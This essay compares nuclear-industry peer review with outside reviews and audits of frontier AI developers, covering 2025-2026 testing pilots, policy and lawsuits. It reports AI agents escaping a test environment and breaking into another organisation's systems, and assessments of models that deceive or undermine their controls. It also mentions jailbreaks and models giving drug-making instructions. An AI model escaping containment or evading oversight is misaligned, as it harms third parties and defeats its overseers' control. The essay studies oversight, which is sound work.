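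To close the gap, Japan relied mainly on a new regulator, which replaced NISA in September 2012. New rules that took effect in July 2013 require each plant to prepare for a tsunami larger than any recorded there, with protection such as sea walls and watertight doors. Since December 2013, companies have also had to reassess safety regularly and send the regulator the results. These rules address the weakness at Fukushima Daiichi much more directly than WANO's design-informed reviews do, but they still depend on honest calculations, as the manipulated earthquake data at Hamaoka showed.

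## First trials: outside reviews of AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have only recently begun to let outsiders examine them closely. The trials of 2025 and 2026 had some of the main features of a nuclear peer review, but none had all of them. Those features are an invitation, practitioners as reviewers, access to people and daily work, a written standard, a follow-up visit and rules on publication.

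### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models. They are direct competitors, so this trial came closest to WANO's principle that operators review one another. According to OpenAI (2025), each company ran its internal safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, a connection that lets software send questions to a model and collect the answers. Both companies relaxed some model safeguards that would otherwise have interfered with the tests.

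The companies published their results at the same time, in late August. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following their original instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's trained-in limits, less well than two of OpenAI's models. In tests of whether models make up facts, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared seriously misaligned (a misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend). But three of OpenAI's models helped with misuse more readily than the fourth, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

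Rivals were therefore willing to criticise each other in public, which WANO's members don't do. They also had less to lose, because anyone with an account could have tested most of what they tested.

OpenAI warned against treating the results as a fair comparison. One set of tests replayed attacks that people had devised against OpenAI's own models, and Claude might have had different weaknesses. WANO reviewers have a similar problem when they judge a foreign plant by the practices at their own. OpenAI also learned from Anthropic's choice of tests, some of which covered situations OpenAI had not prioritized, such as whistleblowing.

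The trial had no equivalent of a follow-up visit. OpenAI responded to Anthropic's criticisms by saying that GPT-5, which it had launched earlier in August, was much better in several of the same areas. Anthropic had tested only the older models, so readers had to take OpenAI's word for the improvement.

### Why testing a model differs from reviewing an organisation

OpenAI could test Claude without visiting Anthropic or speaking to the people who built it. This makes model tests cheap and easy to repeat, and they don't depend on staff being open. But they reveal little about how a company makes decisions. If a tester finds that a model gives dangerous advice, the company may have missed the problem, or it may have known about it and released the model anyway to meet a deadline. The model would give the same answer in both cases, so a reviewer would have to question the staff or read their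 records to find out which happened.

The tests are limited even as evidence about models. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm, so testers can't certify a model as safe based on a good result. They propose separate audits of a company's models, information security and governance. A developer also has many models at once, including internal ones that may have wider permissions than the public product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an outsider who correctly assesses the model a company presents can still reach the wrong conclusion about the company.

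In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from their test environment at OpenAI and broke into another organisation's working systems, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. The paper also argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and norms, such as how it responds to worrying behaviour, as on the model. Apollo Research carries out this kind of assessment and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the timing of the incident supports it.

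### Assessors inside the company

At the start of 2026, outsiders had seen very little of how developers work. The deepest access that Brundage and colleagues knew of in tests before a model's release included limited internal documents, some of the models' written reasoning and one staff interview.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) is the published account of a three-week examination by one employee each from METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The two reviewers had access to OpenAI's code and internal documents and interviewed about a dozen staff. The full 61-page report went to OpenAI.

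OpenAI went further in November, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside assessors. METR is to look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce, a research organisation, is to spend six weeks on site judging how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Six people from Apollo Research are to work inside the company for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers.

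Four months is far longer than any OSART mission. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but also said that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work, and cited a press report that OpenAI had considered buying the company.

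The publication rules give the public more information than WANO's do. Apollo Research will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

The rule for conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This is a reasonable way to keep errors and gossip out of a technical report, but it would seriously limit a review of safety culture. If several engineers said they felt unable to delay a release, Apollo might find no document or log to prove it, and OpenAI would then decide whether the public learned what they had said. WANO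 also keeps such remarks from the public, but its reviewers can base a finding on them and report it to the chief executive.

All three trials depended on the developer's consent. On the other features they compare as follows.

| | Mutual tests, 2025 | METR and Redwood Research, 2026 | Embedded assessments, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | A rival developer | Two outside researchers | Four outside organisations |
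| Access to people and daily work | None needed | Code, documents and interviews | On-site work, with code, data and staff discussions as each assessment requires |
| Standard | Each company's own tests | No common industry standard | Questions agreed for each assessment |
| Follow-up | None in the exercise | A further assessment agreed in outline | OpenAI calls this a first phase |
| Publication | Both companies' results | A public account | Public reports, with possible redactions |

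Only the mutual tests used practitioners from another developer, and they never visited the developer they were testing. The assessors who do visit are specialists in testing AI. They may be better at testing than most developers' staff, but they have not necessarily had to decide whether to delay a product that hundreds of colleagues are waiting to release.

The other large gap is that AI has no equivalent of WANO's written objectives. Brundage and colleagues report that no generally accepted criteria are detailed enough for an audit. A forum of outside evaluators has issued a first standard, AEF-1, but it mostly covers how evaluators should work, including their independence and freedom to choose their methods, and does not describe what an excellent developer would look like.

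### Auditors by the end of 2026

OpenAI has presented its embedded assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

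*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an Illinois law signed in July as the first in any American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The main weakness of an OSART mission is that it happens only by invitation. Large developers covered by the Illinois law will have to undergo audits from 2028 whether or not they invite them.

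But audits and peer reviews serve different purposes. An auditor mainly checks whether a company has done what it promised or what a rule demands, and tells outsiders how far they can rely on that finding. A peer reviewer judges the company against a standard of excellence, and so can criticise it even if it has kept every promise.

Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. An auditor who repeated some of the tests and confirmed that the company finished them before release would pass the company. But a visitor who runs the same tests at another developer might report that the testers had three days for work that takes three weeks at the visitor's own company, and that nobody could remember them ever delaying a release.

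Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers could complete every safety process while drifting towards an accident, so even companies that pass a review may be cause for worry. Normalization of deviance is a gradual process in which people break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and they come to treat the breach as normal. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, for instance, engineers had seen hot gas erode seals on earlier shuttle flights, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are under the same pressures. Because they chose three famous disasters as their cases, their evidence shows how such drift happens but not how often it ends badly.

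Instead of peer review, they recommend evaluators who can get access without a developer's cooperation, whose funding comes from elsewhere, and who can publish what they find. A review by invitation does not meet the first condition. They also observe that people learn to judge frontier systems by building them, so the necessary expertise accumulates inside the developers. The two points are hard to reconcile. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they audit, and people who move between developers and auditors to observe a cooling-off period. These rules protect an audit from bias but exclude many of the people whom WANO would put on a review team. As a compromise, they suggest that recent employees of developers could work on narrow technical parts of an audit.

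Audit is also closer to peer review in their proposal than in ordinary usage. They want auditors to judge a company against industry best practice as well as its own policies, because a company that promises very little can easily keep its promises. Until someone writes that best practice down, the first auditors will probably rely heavily on the companies' own promises.

### How an auditor would assess safety culture

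*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much it takes on trust. At the lowest level, the auditor spends a few weeks on one AI system, interviews key staff and accepts most of what the company tells it. At the second, it spends months and interviews people in safety, security, policy and product teams to check whether the company makes decisions as its policies require. The auditor does not explicitly assess safety culture until the third level, when it stays for years and can examine anything. The fourth is for cases where the audit must detect even determined cheating, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

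Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might become feasible in early 2027 if companies and others invested heavily. They roughly estimated that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the top two. Large developers can afford that, so a shortage of auditors and methods is probably a bigger obstacle than the price.

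A nuclear reviewer would recognize much of what they suggest. Auditors could sit in on meetings, follow a piece of work from start to finish and talk informally with employees. Auditors should check whether people search for hidden weaknesses before these cause harm, and not only whether the right policies exist. Interviews might reveal that a team habitually cuts corners. Culture changes slowly, so an in-depth assessment once or twice a year should be enough, but software would have to monitor the models continuously.

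Like nuclear reviewers, auditors at the two lower levels could find mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss deliberate deception. They would have found Tokyo Electric's falsified records as hard to detect as an OSART team did.

### What outsiders know about safety culture at AI developers

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that they knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier AI company's safety and security culture. Several work for organisations that carry out outside assessments, so they would probably have heard of one. Trials since then have covered models, tests and monitoring. No developer appears to have published a staff survey on its safety and security culture either, although researchers surveyed staff at nearly all American nuclear plants more than a decade ago.

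Public ratings are a partial substitute. Groups such as SaferAI grade developers' published safety policies, and the AI Safety Index also asks experts, some of whom may know things that are not public, to judge each company. But a published policy is a poor guide to how people behave when a deadline approaches, and others can't easily check an expert's general impression.

Former employees have supplied the most direct testimony. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, judged its current models low-risk but personally estimated a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. His estimate was about AI, not the company's conduct. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the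 writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Both men knew their companies from the inside, and Robinson's job had been to describe OpenAI's safety work to the public. But people who resign in protest are not typical of the staff, and those who remain have jobs to protect. A confidential survey or interviews by outsiders could show how many colleagues agreed with the two men, which the public cannot learn from an accusation and a denial.

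No frontier AI developer appears to have hosted a review of its safety culture by practitioners from a rival country. Simpler steps that might come first also seem rare. The six companies that agreed to hire auditors under the White House Accord are all American, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese system that outsiders had tested before release. They expected law, language and political rivalry to make access difficult for foreign assessors, and thought cultural differences could make it harder for those who got in to understand how a company works.

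## The argument from analogy: would the nuclear model work for AI?

### Who has proposed it

Several years before the trials of 2025 and 2026, researchers suggested that AI developers check on one another. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed that developers exchange lessons and show one another that they were following shared norms, so that competition would not push them all to cut corners. It mentioned voluntary membership organisations with strict rules as a possible model.

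In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues use OSART as an example and argue that developers should have to show that they are keeping risks low. Part of the evidence could be a high enough score on a safety-culture assessment by independent reviewers, who would look at things like leaders' commitment to safety, how staff report risks and how much the company spends on safety. OSART missions examine similar things, but a company that needs a good score to carry on has a strong reason to hide its problems.

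Others have looked to the industry's own organisations. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power for two AI consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum. It argues that voluntary initiatives can make good use of developers' expertise. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes a body like INPO with an insurer at its centre. Scholefield and colleagues prefer a treaty under which a network of government AI safety institutes would oversee compulsory audits and could pause development.

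None of these appears to be quite an AI equivalent of WANO, in which practitioners from rival countries would visit one another's companies and give advice.

### Where it fits among the nuclear analogies

Most people who look to nuclear history for lessons about AI have focused on subjects other than peer review. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and sorted them into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. A WANO for AI would fall between the last two, because it would be an international body that deals with the everyday practices domestic regulators examine.

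Many of these works take the IAEA as a model, often for setting standards and checking that countries comply. Critics object that the IAEA has struggled with enforcement and that software is harder to monitor than uranium. They also argue that AI moves too fast, that private companies dominate it, and that countries disagree about its risks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) replies that the main states already largely agree that frontier AI could threaten national security. It adds that although a finished AI model may be intangible, developing one takes very expensive equipment and a lot of energy.

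Peer review by invitation avoids some of these objections. Reviewers don't have to detect a hidden model if the host is willing to show it, and a private association suits an industry of private companies. But such reviews can't catch a country that breaks its promises, which is what many supporters of an "IAEA for AI" want.

Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, warnings about what fails and precedents for radical ideas. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI, which may favour this conclusion. Copying WANO, however, would require the AI industry to resemble the nuclear industry in the ways that made WANO's reviews possible. Six conditions seem to matter most.

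### Whether one company's accident would hurt the others

American nuclear companies pressure one another because, as Rees found, an accident at the worst plant could ruin them all. Trout thinks AI developers are in the same position. An "AI Three Mile Island" could turn the public against the whole industry and set back its growth by years. Even well-intentioned companies could cause such an accident, because each decides for itself whether its systems are safe. If five companies each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23%.

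A lawsuit filed in November 2026 suggests that some outsiders already treat the leading developers as a group. Public Citizen, whose Critical Mass project had once sued over INPO's reports, joined other non-profits in suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs want a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. If they won, even a developer with an excellent safety record might have to stop.

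However, the suit is weak evidence that one company's carelessness hurts the others, because it draws on what leaders have said about the technology as a whole. It also suggests that companies in different countries may not share the same fate. The order would apply to five American companies, and their Chinese competitors could carry on and take their customers. By contrast, Chernobyl ended plans for new reactors in countries that had nothing to do with the accident.

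Smaller failures could even help competitors. If one company's chatbot leaked its users' private messages, many would switch to another chatbot the same day. After Three Mile Island, households in Pennsylvania couldn't switch to a nuclear operator in another country.

A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to keep quiet. Trout describes how, after the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners feared more bad publicity and pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly.

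Nuclear operators also had a financial reason to take advice. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* cites 1998 research that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Avoiding a shutdown saves a plant millions of dollars, but for an AI developer, accepting advice to test a model for three more weeks mostly means a delay. Even in the nuclear industry, some developers of new reactors doubt that they need to cooperate through INPO.

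AI developers probably share the risk of a catastrophe, but much less of the risk of ordinary failures. This shared risk gives them a reason to review one another's precautions against the worst accidents, though, like the American nuclear industry, they may not start until one has happened.

### Finding reviewers who are not rivals

WANO can send a French maintenance manager to a Korean plant because French and Korean operators sell electricity to different customers. The leading AI developers sell similar products to the same customers worldwide, which means that many of the people best qualified to review a developer work for its competitors.

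Peer review is possible between competitors. INPO kept evaluating American reactors after many of them passed to competing companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. But an AI developer that sees how a rival stops its model from making things up might have a better chatbot within months, while a power company that sees how another one trains its operators still sells the same electricity.

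Government institutes, former employees and developers whose models are well behind the best could supply reviewers who have less to gain than direct competitors. But institute staff may never have had to decide whether to release a product, former employees' knowledge soon goes out of date, and a developer that is behind has the most to learn from the host. A mixed team could use people from direct competitors only for subjects where the host has few commercial secrets, such as how to run an incident investigation.

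American antitrust law is another obstacle, because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit their output. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made such an agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

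If public statements can lead to a lawsuit, a confidential visit from a competitor's staff could too. A reviewer might advise the host to spend longer testing its next model, which an engineer would see as ordinary safety advice but a subscriber's lawyer could present as a deal to delay a product. The risk would be smaller if the advice came from the whole team, nobody discussed prices or future release dates, and the host alone decided how to respond.

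Company lawyers would still want more certainty. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might well be enough for peer review, because it would not require the companies to agree on how fast to develop AI.

### Whether anyone agrees on good practice

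WANO's reviewers compare plants with a written description of excellence. AI developers have safety frameworks, which set out how each company will manage severe risks, but these differ a good deal. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo from the University of Oxford, notes that the frameworks lack common terms and structure, and that existing standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy.

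*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) shows how far AI developers are from a common standard. It scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median score was 18%. A developer that matched the highest score any developer received on each criterion would have reached 54%.

These figures support peer review because a typical developer could triple its score by copying what at least one other company already does, without waiting for new research or an official standard. Spreading good practice in this way is one of the main things WANO does. The scores measure written policies, though, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that outsiders often can't tell whether companies follow theirs, which visiting reviewers could check.

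The weakness of this approach is that the best existing practice may still not be good enough. If a review team praises a company for matching the best in the industry, its managers may reasonably think the company is safe, when the industry as a whole has reached only 54%. Japanese nuclear companies all used the same method to estimate tsunamis, and their agreement made it easier to overlook what the method left out.

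### Showing how a company works without giving away secrets

Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and security testers. They suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive information, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI could also summarise documents that are too sensitive to hand over.

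Unlike a financial auditor, however, a peer reviewer from another AI developer would go back to work for a competitor. WANO counts the ideas that reviewers take home as one of the main benefits of its reviews, but in AI some of those ideas could be worth a great deal of money. It is also harder to separate how an AI company works from what it sells. A nuclear reviewer can watch a shift change without learning how to design a reactor, but someone who watches AI researchers decide which training run to stop may learn which methods work.

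State secrets are a different problem, because a foreign reviewer who learned where a developer's security was weak could help a government steal the developer's most capable model. Showing a visitor which of a nuclear plant's alarms don't work creates a similar danger, except that a thief could copy the model and run it elsewhere.

Ord (2022), one of the works in Hatz's review, gives a reason to worry less about leaks. Ord studied the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its strict security, and concluded that even such precautions would not stop key ideas about AI from leaking. If rivals will learn most of the ideas anyway, a carefully run visit adds little to what they learn. But this argument applies only to ideas, so it doesn't make it any safer to show visitors how the company guards its models.

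Reviewers can learn a lot about safety culture from information of little commercial value, such as how long tests took on a model that is already public, who could have delayed its release and what happened to the last employee who objected. Ding's work on nuclear weapons suggests that rivals need less trust to share such information than to share complex technology.

### Whether anyone stands behind the advice

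Executives took INPO's advice seriously partly because they knew that the NRC could close a plant. The White House Accord of September 2026 contains no comparable threat. Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, complains that the accord has no effective means of enforcement and quotes President Trump's praise for the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

The American government has nonetheless used considerable power over developers. ARI (2026), an American policy group, wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A blocked release is a serious threat to a developer, much as a shutdown is to a power company. But if a developer doesn't know what the government objects to, it can't tell whether following the reviewers' advice would help. ARI also noted that three states had passed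 laws on safety frameworks and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published proposals for a federal law. A federal regulator with published rules would give reviewers much better support.

Even then, it would have power only over companies that operate in the United States. A cross-border association would have members under several governments, as WANO does, and its advice would carry more weight in some countries than in others.

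### The case for an insurer

Trout suggests that an insurer could supply some of the missing pressure. Developers have several reasons to take too little care. They can't lose more than they own, however much damage they do. A company that pays for basic safety research shares the benefits with rivals that don't. Many developers are also young companies whose founders are unusually optimistic about risk. An insurer that covers all the main developers has no stake in which one wins the race, and it loses money if any of them has an accident.

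Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for part of the damage. So the insurer has to reduce risk by more than the insurance increases it, for example by inspecting companies, charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited already does this for American nuclear plants, with INPO's help.

Trout would prefer a law requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual insurer they own together. The law would not let a company meet the requirement by setting up an insurer just for itself. The mutual would become the centre of the industry's self-regulation, and Trout thinks the government's approval could protect its safety work from antitrust claims. The Frontier Model Forum has "a very long way to go" before it could play INPO's role.

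This is a serious answer to two of the problems, antitrust and the lack of pressure, but the nuclear precedent is ambiguous. The owners of Three Mile Island already had liability insurance from a different insurer. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals work better than ordinary insurers. But the industry got its new mutual at about the same time as INPO, under a regulator shaken by the accident, so it is hard to know how much the mutual contributed.

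The size of a catastrophe is a bigger difficulty. Trout estimates that commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion. Imagine an accident that would do $500 billion of damage and has a 1% chance of happening each year. A precaution that halved the chance would be worth $2.5 billion a year to society, but would save an insurer with a $20 billion limit only $100 million a year. The insurer would still insist on cheap precautions, which could raise standards at the most careless companies. It would have little reason to insist on a precaution that cost $1 billion a year, even though society would gain from it.

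Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up, although the company did not fund the research. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also considers nuclear power the closest parallel for AI liability. It reports that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on how well they manage risk overall, not only on whether they meet minimum requirements. If they judged AI developers the same way, a good peer review could help a company even without a new law.

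### Whether self-regulation survives commercial pressure

Barkett and colleagues object that self-regulation fails under commercial pressure, even when it is well intentioned. Their clearest example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. Boeing was rushing to compete with Airbus, and its own employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, whose managers overruled agency engineers who raised concerns. Barkett and colleagues see the same arrangement in AI, where developers write their own safety policies and decide whether they have followed them.

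This is a strong objection to letting companies certify themselves, but it applies less to INPO, which sends in reviewers from other companies who don't have to meet the host's deadlines. INPO's reviewers recognised the problem at Peach Bottom early, but the company did little about it until the regulator closed the plant. Reviewers can therefore see that a company has gone wrong, but commercial pressure can easily lead the company to ignore them. This makes peer review a useful addition to a regulator but a poor substitute for one.

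The pressure could also affect reviewers more in AI than it did in nuclear power. If every developer is racing, reviewers from other developers may regard a rushed test as normal. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that people who work on AI safety are much more aware of such dangers than NASA or Boeing were, and that the evidence fits both companies that are learning and companies that are drifting. They propose telling the two apart by studying how companies revise their safety policies. A company that is learning would change them when it discovers something new about safety, while one that is drifting would loosen them when a competitor gets ahead.

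### Reviews every few years

A nuclear plant changes slowly enough that a finding is usually still relevant when the reviewers return two years later. Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions about an AI system could become misleading within days or weeks, so a four-year cycle would be useless for judging models.

Findings about organisations might go out of date less quickly, since safety culture changes more slowly than models do. Brundage and colleagues would add extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. Peer reviewers could assess organisations and leave the constant monitoring of models to software. They could also list the events after which each finding would no longer apply, such as a merger or a new head of safety.

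But an AI developer's culture may change faster than a power company's. If a company doubles its staff every year, then two years after a visit at least three-quarters of its staff will have joined since the reviewers left. A yearly review with a follow-up visit after six months would be more suitable, though it would need four times as many reviewers as WANO's cycle for the same number of hosts. That should be manageable, because there are only a few large developers.

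### A two-week visit

Suppose an American developer invites twelve practitioners for two weeks: four from other American developers, four from China and four from Europe. A European who no longer works for any developer leads the team. Two months before the visit, the host sends every version of its safety policies, a list of incidents and an honest account of its weaknesses. Lawyers agree on which subjects the visitors may not discuss, and check that the host can show the material to foreign nationals without breaking export rules.

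| Who may see it | Material |
|---|---|
| The whole team | Safety policies, incident reports, test schedules for models already on sale, selected meetings, private interviews with staff |
| Two specialists whom the host and the team leader both trust | Results of tests on whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, and records from the monitoring of internal AI agents |
| Nobody on the team | The numbers that make up the trained models, training code and data, details of computer security, prices, future release dates, secret government work |

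In the first week, the visitors trace one finished release from its first safety test to its launch. They compare the time managers had planned for testing with the time the testers got. They interview about 40 employees without their managers present, and check the official incident list against internal messages from a few days chosen at random. The two specialists read the sensitive test results, but tell their colleagues only whether the company acted on them.

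The second week includes an exercise like the ones WANO's reviewers watch on a control-room simulator. In the scenario, an AI agent appears to have escaped from its test environment at two in the morning. The staff on duty have to work out who can stop it, whether that person can be reached and whether anyone needs the chief executive's permission. The visitors would learn more about the company's readiness from this exercise than from spending another hour on its emergency plan.

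By the end, the reviewers might have found that in four of the last five releases, testers had less than half the time they had asked for, and that nobody could remember a test result delaying a launch. A Chinese reviewer might add that the same thing happens at home. The company could then keep its existing policy or give the head of testing the power to postpone a release.

The chief executive and the board would receive the full report, and the regulator could ask to see it. After 90 days the team would publish a summary. The company could correct mistakes and remove secrets, but could not delete a finding just because it was embarrassing. Other developers would receive the general lessons without the company's name. The reviewers would leave their notes behind, although nothing could prevent them from telling their employers or governments what they remembered.

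A visiting review team would probably miss a dangerous flaw in an AI model itself, just as OSART teams miss flaws in a reactor's design. It could not find a flaw in a model the host chose not to mention. It would also miss most weaknesses in computer security, because it would not be allowed to review that subject. If managers had removed bad results from the records before the visit, the team might, with some luck, discover this from an interview or a random check.

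A visiting team would have had a better chance of finding the failure behind the Hugging Face incident than the combination of security flaws that OpenAI's agents used to escape, which it would almost certainly have missed. It could have asked who was responsible for checking that test environments were sealed, and how often anyone tried to break out of them.

Reviewers would find it hardest to notice mistakes that their own companies also make. If all twelve came from developers that rely on reading a model's written reasoning to learn what it intends, they might thoroughly inspect the host's procedures for reading it but never ask whether the reasoning could be misleading.
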